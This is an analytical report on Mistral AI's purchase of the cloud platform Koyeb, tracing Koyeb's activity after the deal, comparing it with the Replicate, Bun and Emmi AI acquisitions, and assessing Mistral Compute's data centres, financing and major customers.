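Koyeb used to report its new features in changelogs. It published 28 between 21 March 2025 and 27 February 2026, or about one every 13 days. The only long gap was nine weeks in the summer.

Two of the 28 came out after the announcement. On 20 February Koyeb introduced manual scaling, which lets a customer set the number of running copies without redeploying. It also released "Koyeb Skills", instructions that help coding agents manage a customer's Koyeb resources. A week later Koyeb reported faster deployments and added one-click installation of OpenClaw, an open platform for AI agents. Koyeb had probably finished most of this work before the deal.

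Koyeb then stopped publishing updates. Systems Digest collects posts from technology companies' blogs, and its May listing had no Koyeb posts from after February. In November, Koyeb's home page still presented the 27 February changelog as the team's latest update. At its earlier pace, Koyeb would have published about 20 more by then. The summer gap of 2025 shows that Koyeb could publish nothing for two months without anything being wrong, but it doesn't show the same for eight months.

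Koyeb stopped announcing updates just as its engineers were due to join Mistral. This is the strongest sign that they moved to other work, and it is better evidence than the announcement because it wasn't meant to impress anyone. Koyeb had been advertising quite small fixes, so it is hard to see why it would have hidden larger ones from paying customers, though it could have kept improving the software without writing about it.

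In March, some of those customers reported problems on Koyeb's forum. Seven threads, mostly from around 23 March, describe deployments that failed, would not start or could not be cancelled. Several probably concern the same fault. Of the 16 threads that users opened that month, six had no reply by 1 April, though a few were only days old. One of the six came from a user who could not type into the support chat, which Koyeb had named in February as one of the two best ways to reach it. The forum may have had as many unanswered questions before the sale, so these numbers can't show that support got worse.

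Someone was still maintaining the platform in late April. On 27 April, new applications were slow to start and sleeping ones were slow to wake for about an hour. Koyeb posted that "we are continuing to work on a fix", according to IsDown's *Delay provisioning and wake up* (2026). Staff also had to update the payment system and the documentation when sign-up charges changed over the following months.

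In August, six months after the announcement and five months after the team's planned move, Koyeb's documentation still had a banner reading "Koyeb is joining Mistral AI". The banner alone is weak evidence of whether the sale had closed. Koyeb's staff may have left it up because they had little reason to update a website that they expected to fold into Mistral Compute.

The platform was still on sale in November. The L40S and A100 GPUs cost the same as in April, and Koyeb still reported ten data centres. It was also offering start-ups up to $30,000 in credits. A business about to shut down would not normally seek new customers this way, unless the offer was also left over from earlier.

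Koyeb's status page remained active into December, but its latest notices don't prove that an engineer was on duty. Outages.live, which tracks cloud companies' status pages, counted 35 incidents at Koyeb in the 90 days to 4 December, spread over 11 days and with a median length of nine minutes. The six most recent were all faults at suppliers, five at Cloudflare and one at GitHub. Software can copy such notices from a supplier automatically, and the notice for 4 December contained only a change in the status of a Cloudflare component, with no explanation from Koyeb.

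This looks like maintenance. Customers could still buy the service, and staff repaired it and adjusted the billing, but they had stopped announcing improvements.

### Signs of Koyeb inside Mistral

If Mistral was also buying technology, Koyeb's software should be appearing in Mistral's cloud. No public product description clearly shows this, but most public sources wouldn't show it even if Mistral were using the software.

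Mistral's product changelog does not mention Koyeb in any entry up to 22 October 2026, but this is almost no evidence about what Mistral bought. Mistral uses the changelog for models and for features that developers can call from their programs, and a new scheduler in a data centre is neither. The changelog also omits the launch of Mistral Compute in June 2025.

Mistral AI's list of key dates in its history runs to April 2026 and includes the launch of Mistral Compute, an environmental study and the hiring of the hundredth employee, but leaves out Koyeb, the company's first acquisition. That suggests Mistral did not regard the purchase as a milestone, or didn't think it would interest customers. The omission doesn't show what Koyeb's engineers were doing. In August, the summary of Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) promised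 customers a choice of regions for running models, again without naming Koyeb. Koyeb's engineers knew how to run programs in several regions, so they may have helped, but they could have done so without using any of Koyeb's code.

Whatever happened internally, the service Koyeb sold to the public had not merged with Mistral Compute by November. Koyeb still had its own plans, payment system and price list in August, and it was still selling the service under its own name in November. It had announced a gradual transition, but by late autumn the transition was at least slower than a customer would have guessed.

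Mistral may still have integrated some of Koyeb's technology. Its engineers could have copied Koyeb's software onto Mistral's own servers and left the old platform as it was. They would have had good reason to leave it, since moving tens of thousands of small applications brings risk and very little revenue. Users of Mistral Compute couldn't tell whose scheduler had started their programs.

Some of Koyeb's technology has probably gone into Mistral's systems, because Mistral hired the people who wrote it and gave them a similar problem. How much is unknown. A technical post by one of the engineers would settle the question, as would a Mistral service with Koyeb's distinctive features, such as separate light and deep sleep. Evidence that Mistral had dropped the technology would have to be just as specific, such as a description of Mistral Compute showing that it uses different software throughout.

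### Replicate, Bun and Emmi AI

Three similar purchases help to show what is unusual about this one. In November 2025 Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites and applications, announced that it was buying Replicate, a platform where developers run AI models through an API. The following month Anthropic announced the purchase of Bun, a free tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Emmi AI was Mistral's second acquisition, in May 2026. The companies announced these plans:

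| Purchase | Staff | Product | Customers or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb by Mistral | All to work on Mistral Compute | To continue, then become part of Mistral Compute | Existing plans kept; newcomers start on a paid plan |
| Replicate by Cloudflare | To speed up Cloudflare's work on inference and containers | To continue as a distinct brand, connected to Cloudflare's platform | API and existing models to keep working |
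| Bun by Anthropic | To join Anthropic | To stay open source, with further investment | Still free for everyone |
| Emmi AI by Mistral | To join Mistral's Science and Applied AI teams | Models to complement Mistral's | No terms announced for existing customers |

Cloudflare's purchase of Replicate comes closest to buying a business. Replicate (2025) promised to "carry on as a distinct brand" and told developers that anything they had built would keep running. In *Replicate is joining Cloudflare*, Kozlov and Firshman planned to connect it to Workers, the Cloudflare service on which developers already built applications. Cloudflare also wanted the staff, whom it expected to accelerate its own plans for inference and containers (Cloudflare, 2025). Mistral wanted something similar from Koyeb's engineers.

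Koyeb's customers suited Mistral less well than Replicate's suited Cloudflare. Cloudflare already sold to individual developers, so each Replicate user was a likely customer for its other services. Koyeb's typical customer had a small application and a bill of a few dollars, and was unlikely to buy the capacity Mistral was installing. Mistral therefore had less to gain than Cloudflare from keeping such customers, and hardly anything to gain from finding more.

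Cloudflare was also clearer about the closing. Two weeks after the announcement, Jansson and Firshman wrote in *Why Replicate is joining Cloudflare* that Replicate was "officially part of Cloudflare" as of that day. Koyeb's website had no such statement, and its customers saw a banner in the present tense for months.

Anthropic bought Bun, a product it already depended on. Its coding tool, Claude Code, reached millions of users as a Bun program, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR*. If Bun had stopped working, so would Claude Code, which was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Bun was free, so Anthropic did not buy it for paying customers. Anthropic promised to keep Bun under the permissive MIT licence and to keep investing in it for all JavaScript developers.

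Bun is also the only one of the three cases with good evidence from well after the announcement. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison discussed a huge rewrite of Bun that its founder, Jarred Sumner, had carried out at Anthropic with teams of AI agents. The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Seven months after buying Bun, Anthropic was spending heavily on the product itself, whereas Koyeb had by then published no new features for more than four months. Mistral had no comparable reason to invest in Koyeb's public platform, because nothing suggests that any Mistral product depended on it before the deal.

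Mistral was more open about wanting Emmi's people. It announced that Emmi's founders and more than 30 researchers and engineers would join its teams that same month, and that Emmi's models would complement its own. It made no promises about Emmi's name or existing customers. Koyeb had to make such promises because thousands of outside programs were running on its servers, and switching them off would have angered people who might later buy from Mistral. A company like Emmi, which builds models for industrial firms, can wind down or transfer its projects more quietly.

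The prices also suggest that Mistral was paying for more than headcount. French Tech Journal reported a bid of more than €300 million for Emmi, which comes to as much as €10 million per person, compared with roughly €1.5 million at Koyeb. Mistral evidently considered Emmi's researchers and models much scarcer than sixteen good cloud engineers with a working platform.

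## Mistral Compute: data centres, customers and money

Koyeb's engineers joined Mistral to work on Mistral Compute, so the value of hiring them depends on how large that business becomes. By December 2026 Mistral had secured several billion euros for it in loans, investment and customer commitments, but most of the capacity it had promised did not exist yet.

### What an AI cloud is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run general clouds, which rent out ordinary servers, storage, databases and hundreds of other services as well as AI. The heating firm could keep its accounts, website and chatbot there.

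Other companies, such as CoreWeave, the best-known American example, mainly rent out GPUs. Their typical customer rents hundreds or thousands of connected GPUs for months or years, and brings its own models and much of its own software. The heating firm would have no use for that. It would do better to buy answers through an API, which lets its website send a question to a model and get the reply. The firm would then pay for each answer, but it couldn't run its own programs on the provider's machines.

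An AI cloud rents out GPUs and supplies the software to train, adapt and run models on them. Customers can rent whole machines or pay only for a model's answers. An AI cloud lacks most of what a general cloud sells, such as accounting databases. The two categories overlap, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs and sell model answers.

Mistral already sold access to its models through an API when it launched Mistral Compute, an AI cloud, in June 2025. The cloud was still mostly a plan. In a statement that Nvidia published, Mensch described what the infrastructure would give companies and the public sector, and Mistral had not yet brought the first 18,000 GPUs into service.

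### What Mistral sells now

Mistral's range grew most in August 2026. These were its main cloud products that autumn:

| Product | What the customer gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Endpoints | A choice of Europe or the United States for inference | Generally available since August |
| Priority Tier | Committed service levels, including custom limits on usage and an uptime guarantee | Public preview since August |
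| Other developers' open models | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same terms as Mistral's models | Announced in August, with more to follow |
| Long-term capacity | Several years' access to GPUs for training, adapting or running models | On sale, though Mistral has yet to build most of it |

With Regional Endpoints, the heating firm can have its customers' questions answered on machines in Europe, though Mistral AI allows limited transfers to its subprocessors, some of which may handle data outside the chosen region. Every data centre Mistral has announced for itself is in Europe, so the American option presumably runs on another company's machines.

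The Priority Tier is for customers who can't tolerate a slow or overloaded service. Many users share an ordinary API, and at busy times the provider may delay or refuse requests. Priority customers get a contractual commitment on availability.

Hosting GLM-5.2 is the clearest sign that Mistral has moved beyond selling its own models. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*, explains that a customer could use a Mistral model for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for difficult programming without a second cloud provider, technical connection or compliance check. Amazon and Microsoft already offer a similar choice through Bedrock and Azure AI Foundry. Hosting lets Mistral earn money from customers who prefer a rival's open model, but it also makes it easier for customers to stop using Mistral's own models.

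Mistral Compute therefore fits the definition of an AI cloud, but it is less clear how many people use it. In the August announcement, fourteen months after launch, Mistral AI wrote that most of its customers ran its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments", and that some of them also needed capacity from Mistral.

It also still had no simple way to host an ordinary application next to a model. Customers could do that only on Koyeb's separate platform.

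### Bruyères-le-Châtel

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Eclairion, a French specialist in high-density data centres, built it. The two companies announced the project in February 2025.

On 30 March 2026 Mistral announced that it had borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for the site (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). The seven lenders were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG. Linklaters, the law firm that advised them, describes the loan as Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of GPUs. In such a loan, the lenders rely mainly on the project's equipment and income for repayment and have only a limited claim on the borrower's other assets.

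The banks therefore had to judge whether these particular GPUs would earn enough, so the loan is better evidence of expected demand than an ordinary corporate loan. Two of the seven lenders had other ties to Mistral (Bpifrance is a shareholder and HSBC is a customer), but the other five had no such obvious reason to be generous.

The loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU, including installation, operation and maintenance. Lenders rarely cover the full cost of a project, so the real cost may be higher. As a rough guide, Koyeb charged $5.50 an hour for a B200, a slightly older Nvidia GPU. At that price, a GPU brings in $60,000 after about 15 months of continuous rental, or 30 months if it stands idle half the time, before Mistral pays for electricity, the building and interest. Software that keeps GPUs busy can therefore be worth a lot of money. Large customers would expect a discount, and GPUs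 that Mistral uses to train its own models bring in no rent.

Linklaters expected the new GPUs to be running in the second quarter of 2026 and to bring Mistral's total to 44 megawatts. In June, Nvidia wrote that Mistral's first deployment was "already operational" with 18,000 GB200 systems, but it also wrote in the same post that Mistral "is building" the 44-megawatt data centre. In May, w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) had referred to an existing 40-megawatt training site there.

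The two groups of GPUs probably overlap. Mistral originally planned to run 18,000 GPUs on 40 megawatts, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, adding another 13,800 would bring the total to about 70 megawatts, far more than the 44 that Mistral reported. The simplest explanation is that the loan paid for most of the 18,000 and that Nvidia used the model names loosely. Laurent noted in March that Mistral had not specified how much of the 44 megawatts the new chips would use.

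Some of the site was therefore almost certainly running by June 2026, and probably most of it. No firm opening date for the full 44 megawatts has appeared.

According to Laurent, Fluidstack, a formerly British company that is now American, was supposed to help install the equipment at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Bloomberg reported in March that Fluidstack had dropped out of a separate $10 billion data-centre project in France, at Bosquel in the Somme, to concentrate on the United States. Mistral did not mention its industrial partners when it announced the loan, so it is unclear whether Fluidstack has finished its work at Mistral's site, is still involved or has been replaced.

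### Les Ulis and Borlänge

In late May 2026 Mistral announced a smaller data centre at Les Ulis, also south of Paris, with 10 megawatts for inference. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* gives the date as the second half of 2026, and w.media gives the third quarter for full operation. No report from the autumn confirms that it opened.

Two weeks later, Mistral and the data-centre company Digital Realty announced that Digital Realty would host a 10-megawatt Mistral cluster on its Paris South campus (Režić (2026), in *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty*). This is probably the same project as the one at Les Ulis, because the size, area and timing match. If so, Mistral is a tenant there, and adding the two announcements together would count the same 10 megawatts twice.

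Mistral will also lease its capacity in Sweden, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). In February 2026 it announced a €1.2 billion investment at Borlänge with the Swedish company EcoDataCenter, which will design, build and operate the facility, according to Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre*. EcoDataCenter began building in September 2025 on the site of a former paper mill. Data Center Map, a directory of data centres, lists the facility as under construction, with the first phase due in early 2027, so RTÉ was premature in calling it an "existing" facility.

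The size of the Swedish site is uncertain. AI Directory's *Mistral AI plans €1.2B Sweden AI data center* puts it at 23 megawatts, but also gives a target date of the second quarter of 2026, which contradicts the other reports. If the site is 23 megawatts, Mistral would be spending about €52 million per megawatt. That is high, though the total could include years of rent and a generation of chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered. The 23-megawatt figure might also cover only the first phase.

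### Fouju

The largest site is at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. Mistral, Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an Emirati investment firm, are developing a campus there through a joint venture called Campus AI. It is a €50 billion project, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, and the partners want it to reach 1.4 gigawatts. In June they announced plans for a second site and up to 3 gigawatts across France (Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026)).

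Mistral has reserved 96 megawatts at the campus, rising to as much as 200, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The 1.4 gigawatts often cited in articles about Mistral is the final size of the whole campus, which Mistral shares with other customers.

RTE (2026), which operates the French electricity grid, agreed in January to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029, with equipment that can later handle the full load.

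Campus AI got its environmental permits on 29 July and its building permit on 28 August, according to the local authority's timetable, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026). Work on the first phase was to start in September, and the first three data centres should open in early 2028. But the timetable also lists archaeological digs on 15 hectares until the end of 2026 and dates the first phase of construction to 2027–2028, so the September work was probably preparation.

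By 9 October opponents had filed five legal challenges, four of them recent, according to Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026). This opinion column is scornful of the opponents, but that is no reason to doubt the count. Under French law, such a challenge stops construction only if a judge orders a halt. It can still delay a project, because lenders may hesitate to finance a building whose permit a court could cancel. Residents were still organising against the campus in November, according to Celnik (2026), in *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)*.

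### How close Mistral is to its targets

The latest known position of each site is as follows:

| Site | Mistral's capacity | Financing | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | $830 million loan for 13,800 GPUs | Running at least in part by June 2026 |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | Part of a €4 billion programme | Due in the second half of 2026; opening not confirmed |
| Borlänge | Perhaps 23 MW | €1.2 billion commitment | Under construction; first phase due in early 2027 |
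| Fouju | 96 MW, with a rise to 200 MW planned | Joint venture with other investors | Permits granted and under challenge; due in early 2028 |
| Sites not yet named | At least 720 MW | Not identified | Planned for 2030 |

Mistral aims for 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. The sites that should be open by the end of 2027 add up to only 77 megawatts. Fouju's first 96 megawatts, due a few months later, would bring the total to 173, still short of the 2027 target.

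Mistral may still be able to say it has met its 2027 target, depending on what counts towards it. Euronews (2026) reported that Mistral wanted to "build" 200 megawatts by then, while Linklaters wrote that it wanted to "secure" them. Mistral already has up to 277 megawatts if signed reservations count. But if the target covers only running machines, it needs another 123 megawatts within about a year, which would have to come from sites it has not announced or from a Swedish site larger than the only reported figure suggests.

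Even if Mistral takes all 200 megawatts at Fouju, it will still be more than 700 megawatts short of its 2030 target. The planned second Campus AI site could supply some of that.

### European Compute Units

In August 2026 Mistral introduced a contract unit, the European Compute Unit (ECU), to deal with a problem in financing data centres. A company can hardly borrow billions to build them without showing that someone will pay to use them, but customers don't like to commit to a data centre that may never open.

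A manufacturer that expects to need a lot of computing for AI over the next few years can sign a contract with Mistral for a certain number of ECUs. Lacroix said in an interview that the commitment runs for around five years and the customer cannot leave early (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*).

Mistral uses its customers' combined commitments to decide how much capacity to build and where, and can show them to lenders as future income. When the capacity opens, the manufacturer spends its ECUs on whatever it then needs from Mistral Compute. It might train a model one year and run it the next. This flexibility is valuable because few companies know in 2026 what kind of AI they will be using in 2030.

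Stanciuc points out that the customer carries the risk of late delivery. If Mistral had promised the manufacturer capacity at Fouju and a court cancelled the building permit, the manufacturer would have to wait or buy computing elsewhere. The manufacturer's protection depends on details that Mistral has not published, such as whether customers pay in advance and whether they get compensation or a refund after a long delay.

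The customer may also end up paying too much. Koyeb cut the price of its L40S GPUs by 23% in November 2025, and a five-year contract at a fixed price would look expensive after a few such cuts. But guaranteed capacity would be valuable if GPUs became scarce.

The first five companies to sign were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consulting firm Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state institution Caisse des Dépôts. Kitson also lists Factory, an American developer of coding agents. That looks like a misreading, since Factory's chief executive only praises the hosting of open models in Mistral's announcement.

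Stanciuc objects that ASML is both an investor in Mistral and a customer. It led Mistral's 2025 funding round and has now promised to buy the computing that its own investment helps to pay for. An order from a shareholder is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated customer. Stanciuc also counts Caisse des Dépôts as the French state, which has political reasons to support Mistral.

The objection is right, but it doesn't make ASML's order worthless. ASML owns 11% of Mistral, so if it spent €100 on computing it didn't need, just to help Mistral, it would get back at most about €11 through its stake and lose the rest.

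Large orders also raise a company's valuation. At the price of the September 2026 round, the stake ASML bought for €1.3 billion was worth about €2 billion. If the ECU order contributed to that increase, it could have been worthwhile for ASML even if some of the capacity went unused. But Mistral's growing revenue and its agreement with Microsoft probably mattered more to the new investors.

Amadeus and Capgemini are better evidence because neither appears among the investors named in reports of the round. Both accepted a five-year contract with no early exit, a much stronger commitment than the letters of intent that often accompany such announcements. The ECUs therefore show that at least a few large European companies want long-term capacity from Mistral and will accept some risk to get it. They don't show how many others do, and without the contract sums, it is impossible to tell whether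 the five would fill 10 megawatts or 200.

### Microsoft as a customer

Mistral's largest known computing customer is Microsoft, whose general cloud competes with Mistral's. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's European GPU capacity to develop AI and support its own cloud services, in what they called a "multibillion dollar commitment". Mistral will add thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell.

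Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft's customers will be able to develop software using Mistral's data centres in France. Microsoft also added two Mistral models, Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Mensch declined to give Dastin details of the agreement, so its exact value, length and number of GPUs are unknown.

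The published description is at least consistent, since "thousands" of GPUs for several years could plausibly cost billions of dollars. Ten thousand GPUs at Koyeb's price of $5.50 an hour would cost about $480 million a year, or $1.9 billion over four years. Vera Rubin GPUs should cost more than that, but a customer of Microsoft's size should pay less than list price.

Even at $2 billion spread over five years, such a contract would bring in $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's entire annualised revenue in February. It would also make Mistral Compute heavily dependent on a single customer that builds its own data centres and could stop renting when the contract ends.

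Like ASML, Microsoft is both a customer of Mistral and a shareholder. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Dastin that the July agreement included no new investment. The conflict of interest seems less important in this case, because Microsoft was short of computing capacity in Europe and billions of dollars is a lot to spend on supporting a small shareholding. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties*, interprets the deal as being as much about capacity and keeping options open as about European control over AI. Microsoft presented Mistral as one option among several.

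On that reading, the agreement is better evidence of demand for Mistral's machines than for its software. Microsoft has its own systems for starting, isolating and scaling customers' programs, and it may well want GPUs with as little of Mistral's software on them as possible. Koyeb's technology would matter more to companies such as Amadeus, which don't run a public cloud.

Bruyères-le-Châtel seems to have roughly 2.4 kilowatts of power per GPU. At that rate, Microsoft's 10,000 GPUs would need 24 megawatts, nearly a third of the capacity Mistral should have by the end of 2027. Mistral has to divide the rest among ECU customers, API users and the training of its own models.

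### HUMAIN

On 24 August 2026, Mistral announced a collaboration with the Saudi AI company HUMAIN and valued the deal in the "hundreds of millions of Euros". The companies plan to develop models that work well in Arabic, starting with cybersecurity and voice, and to jointly sell AI to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia.

The agreement does not guarantee Mistral any new capacity, because Mistral will only "explore" using HUMAIN's data centres. The announcement does not make clear how much of the money HUMAIN will pay to Mistral, how much Mistral might pay for computing, or over how many years. It also ends with a warning that later commercial agreements may change the results, so some of the terms were probably still open. HUMAIN is better regarded as a possible large customer for Mistral's models than as part of Mistral Compute.

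### The €3 billion round

Samsung Electronics led Mistral's September 2026 funding round together with the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish investment firm EQT manages. BlackRock's funds and the state of Luxembourg were among the new shareholders, and ASML, Nvidia and Bpifrance invested again.

Mistral's headline valuation rose by about 80% in a year, to more than €21 billion, but part of that increase is the new cash. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) calculates that the value of the existing shares rose by about 54%, and that the new investors got less than 14.3% of the company. It notes that Mistral did not specify whether all the shares were new. If employees or early investors sold some of their shares, part of the €3 billion went to them and is not available for data centres.

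Mistral plans to spend the money on research, computing capacity, infrastructure and expansion abroad, according to *Mistral raises €3bn to scale sovereign AI infrastructure* (Uffindell, 2026). The company reported more than 125 large corporate customers, compared with more than 100 in February. This growth is modest, but a few of the newer commitments are very large.

Even if all €3 billion went into data centres, it would pay for only a small part of the 1 gigawatt. In May Mistral had a €4 billion programme. If that pays for the 200 megawatts it wants by the end of 2027, a full gigawatt would cost €20 billion. Fouju's budget is €50 billion for 1.4 gigawatts, or about €36 billion per gigawatt. By these rough estimates, Mistral and its partners would need several times what Mistral has raised so far, though the budgets may cover different things.

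Mistral doesn't have to pay all of this upfront. EcoDataCenter and Campus AI put up the buildings, and Mistral pays to use them over time. Banks can lend against the GPUs, as they did at Bruyères-le-Châtel. But Mistral owes rent and loan repayments whether or not customers are using the machines, and FW.MEDIA adds that an infrastructure company has to replace its GPUs before they become too old. A lender would therefore want signed customers for most of a new site before financing its chips, and Mistral will need many more contracts like those with Microsoft and the ECU group to reach 1 gigawatt.

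## Whether owning the cloud software makes Mistral a full-stack company

Koyeb was cheap compared with what Mistral is spending on chips and data centres. French Tech Journal estimated the price at about $29 million, which is 3.5% of the $830 million loan for the GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral still presented the purchase as a step towards becoming a "full-stack AI champion", a phrase with two quite different meanings.

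In the strict sense, a full-stack company controls every layer itself, from the data centre to the application, which hardly any company does. Google comes close, since it runs its own data centres, designs some of its own AI chips and develops its own models, but other companies manufacture the chips. In the loose sense, a full-stack company sells every layer, whoever makes it, so a reseller with no engineers could qualify by putting several suppliers' products on one bill.

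### What Mistral owns, leases and buys

| Layer | How Mistral gets it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | Leases, plus a share in the Fouju project | Eclairion, Digital Realty, EcoDataCenter |
| Chips and servers | Buys, partly with borrowed money | Nvidia and the lending banks |
| Software that assigns machines | Owns its own tools and, if the sale closed, Koyeb's platform | Publishers of the programs Koyeb built on |
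| Model serving | Owns its models and hosts one from another developer | Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2 |
| Applications | Owns its own products | Customers, who write the rest |

Mistral is a tenant even at its main site. Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* lists Eclairion as the owner and dates Mistral's multi-year agreement to February 2025. Eclairion offers up to 60 megawatts there, according to the trade publication DCD, so Mistral, which has 44, could add at most 16 at that site. DirectIndustry's *How Far Will Mistral AI Go?* (December 2025) described Mistral's move into "dedicated data centers", which is accurate if "dedicated" does not mean "owned".

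Mistral does own the chips it buys, but Nvidia decides what they can do, what they cost and who gets them first.

Mistral's executives seem to use the loose sense of "full-stack". In EcoDataCenter's announcement of the Swedish site (2026), Mensch spoke of "a fully vertical offer", although EcoDataCenter will run the facility and Nvidia will supply its GPUs.

Buying Koyeb therefore gave Mistral more control over one layer, the software that assigns machines. Mistral is still not full-stack in the strict sense, because it depends on others for the two lowest layers, and buying software could not change that. It is nearly full-stack in the loose sense. The main gap is hosting for ordinary applications, which only Koyeb's separate platform offers.

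### The argument for buying Koyeb

Koyeb could be a good purchase whatever Mistral calls itself. The commercial argument has three premises:

1. Mistral had models and machines but lacked software for sharing the machines among many customers.
2. Koyeb's software and staff fill that gap.
3. A company that runs both the models and the machines can serve customers better or more cheaply.

### Whether Mistral lacked the software

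Mistral had little need for such software in its first two years. It trained its models on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, BeBeez reported in September 2025, and those companies' systems assigned the machines. Mistral also relied on partners for its own first cluster. BeBeez named Eclairion and Scaleway, where Koyeb's founders used to work. Fluidstack, which calls itself an AI cloud platform, announced that it was building the cluster with Eclairion.

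Mistral already had many customers sharing its GPUs through the API. But API customers send text, and only Mistral's own program runs on the GPU. A customer who rents computing capacity brings a program that Mistral has never seen. Mistral has to isolate that program from other customers' programs and measure the resources it uses.

The main objection comes from Mistral's own launch announcement, published eight months before the Koyeb deal. *Mistral Compute* (2025) promised "orchestration", meaning software that assigns and manages machines, and everything from bare-metal servers to a "fully-managed PaaS" (platform as a service), which is essentially what Koyeb sold. Mistral added that it had built "a robust AI platform" for its own training and was now opening it to others.

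If all of that had been ready, Mistral would have had little need for Koyeb's platform. But the announcement describes what Mistral Compute "will provide", and a platform for a company's own researchers can omit much of what a platform for outside customers needs, such as safeguards against users who try to read each other's memory or mine cryptocurrency.

Mistral's early customers may not have needed to share GPUs much either. The company named ten launch partners, including BNP Paribas, Orange and Thales. If ten customers split 18,000 GPUs equally, each gets 1,800, and a few engineers can assign those by hand. Software like Koyeb's becomes necessary when hundreds of customers each want a few GPUs for a few hours.

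The premise is therefore probably true in a narrower form. Mistral had software for its own work and for large tenants, and some experience with sandboxes, but no mature system for running many outsiders' programs side by side. This fits Lacroix's February statement, quoted by Techzine, that Koyeb would "accelerate our development on the Compute front", which implies that Mistral had already started.

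### Whether Koyeb's software suits Mistral's machines

Koyeb ran tens of thousands of mostly small, independent applications, and its largest instance had eight GPUs. If an application stopped, the scheduler restarted it on any server with room. Training a large model, by contrast, is a single job on thousands of GPUs that exchange results many times a minute. A scheduler for this work has to allocate all of them at once, close together on a fast network, and if one GPU fails, the whole job may have to return to its last saved state.

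*The Mistral–Koyeb Deal and the Shift Toward Architectural Maturity in AI* (Varughese, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Training clusters must get through as much work as possible, while inference must answer quickly. Vineeth Varughese, who markets cloud products for Akamai, a company that sells computing in many locations, concludes that inference should run in many places near its users. The distinction is sound, but his conclusion is doubtful for a chatbot. Borlänge is about 1,500 kilometres from Paris, and light in a fibre makes the round trip in 15 milliseconds. Even if real networks take three times as long, the homeowner with the broken boiler won't notice the delay in an answer that takes several seconds to write.

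Mistral's hardware also differs from Koyeb's. Koyeb's GPUs, from the L40S to the B200, normally go into servers with Intel or AMD processors. Nvidia pairs the GB300 with its own Grace processor, which uses a different instruction set, so customers would have to rebuild many of their containers. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72 linked GPUs, and Mistral's 13,800 GPUs would fill almost exactly 192 racks. Koyeb's method of dividing an eight-GPU server into equal slices would need considerable work to suit these racks.

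Mistral AI wrote in August that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or clouds. A bank that does this has its own network rules, may allow no outside connection and may already use Kubernetes, which Koyeb had abandoned for running customers' programs. The bank's users are also all its own departments, so it doesn't need to isolate strangers from each other.

Koyeb's experience is more useful here than its product. Its engineers had learned to install their platform on other companies' bare-metal servers, over networks they treated as untrusted. Installing software in a bank's server room presents many of the same problems, but Mistral may not always be able to access the servers to fix them, as Koyeb's staff could.

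How much carries over depends on the task:

| Mistral's task | Nearest thing Koyeb had done | What probably carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Training on thousands of GPUs | GPU instances with up to eight GPUs | Experience of running servers, but little software |
| Inference with large models | Running whatever model a customer brought | Adding and removing copies, but not faster answers from each copy |
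| Hosting customers' programs | Its main product | Most of the software |
| Sandboxes and MCP servers | A public preview and ordinary web hosting | Most of the software, after more development |
| Installing models on customers' hardware | Opening regions on rented servers | Methods of installation and some components |

Koyeb's software is best suited to work that has earned Mistral Compute little so far. Microsoft and the companies that bought European Compute Units mainly want capacity in bulk. The second premise is therefore truer of Koyeb's staff than of its software. An engineer who has built one scheduler can help build another, and Koyeb's engineers had been doing such work since their time at Scaleway.

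Prabhu Ram, an analyst at Cybermedia Research, was more confident. A trade article from the day after the announcement, reposted on longform.social as *Mistral AI deepens compute ambitions with Koyeb acquisition* (2026), quotes him as saying that Koyeb enables "better on-premises deployments, GPU optimization, and AI inference scaling". Mistral had listed the same three benefits in the same order, so his statement adds little evidence.

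### Whether one supplier serves customers better

One advantage of owning both models and machines is that a company can put its GPUs to other work when demand is low. If offices send few questions to Mistral's API at night, Mistral can move GPUs from answering questions to training until the morning. If it rented its GPUs from a cloud company by the month, it would pay for the quiet hours too. If it only rented GPUs out, it couldn't use the ones its tenants left idle.

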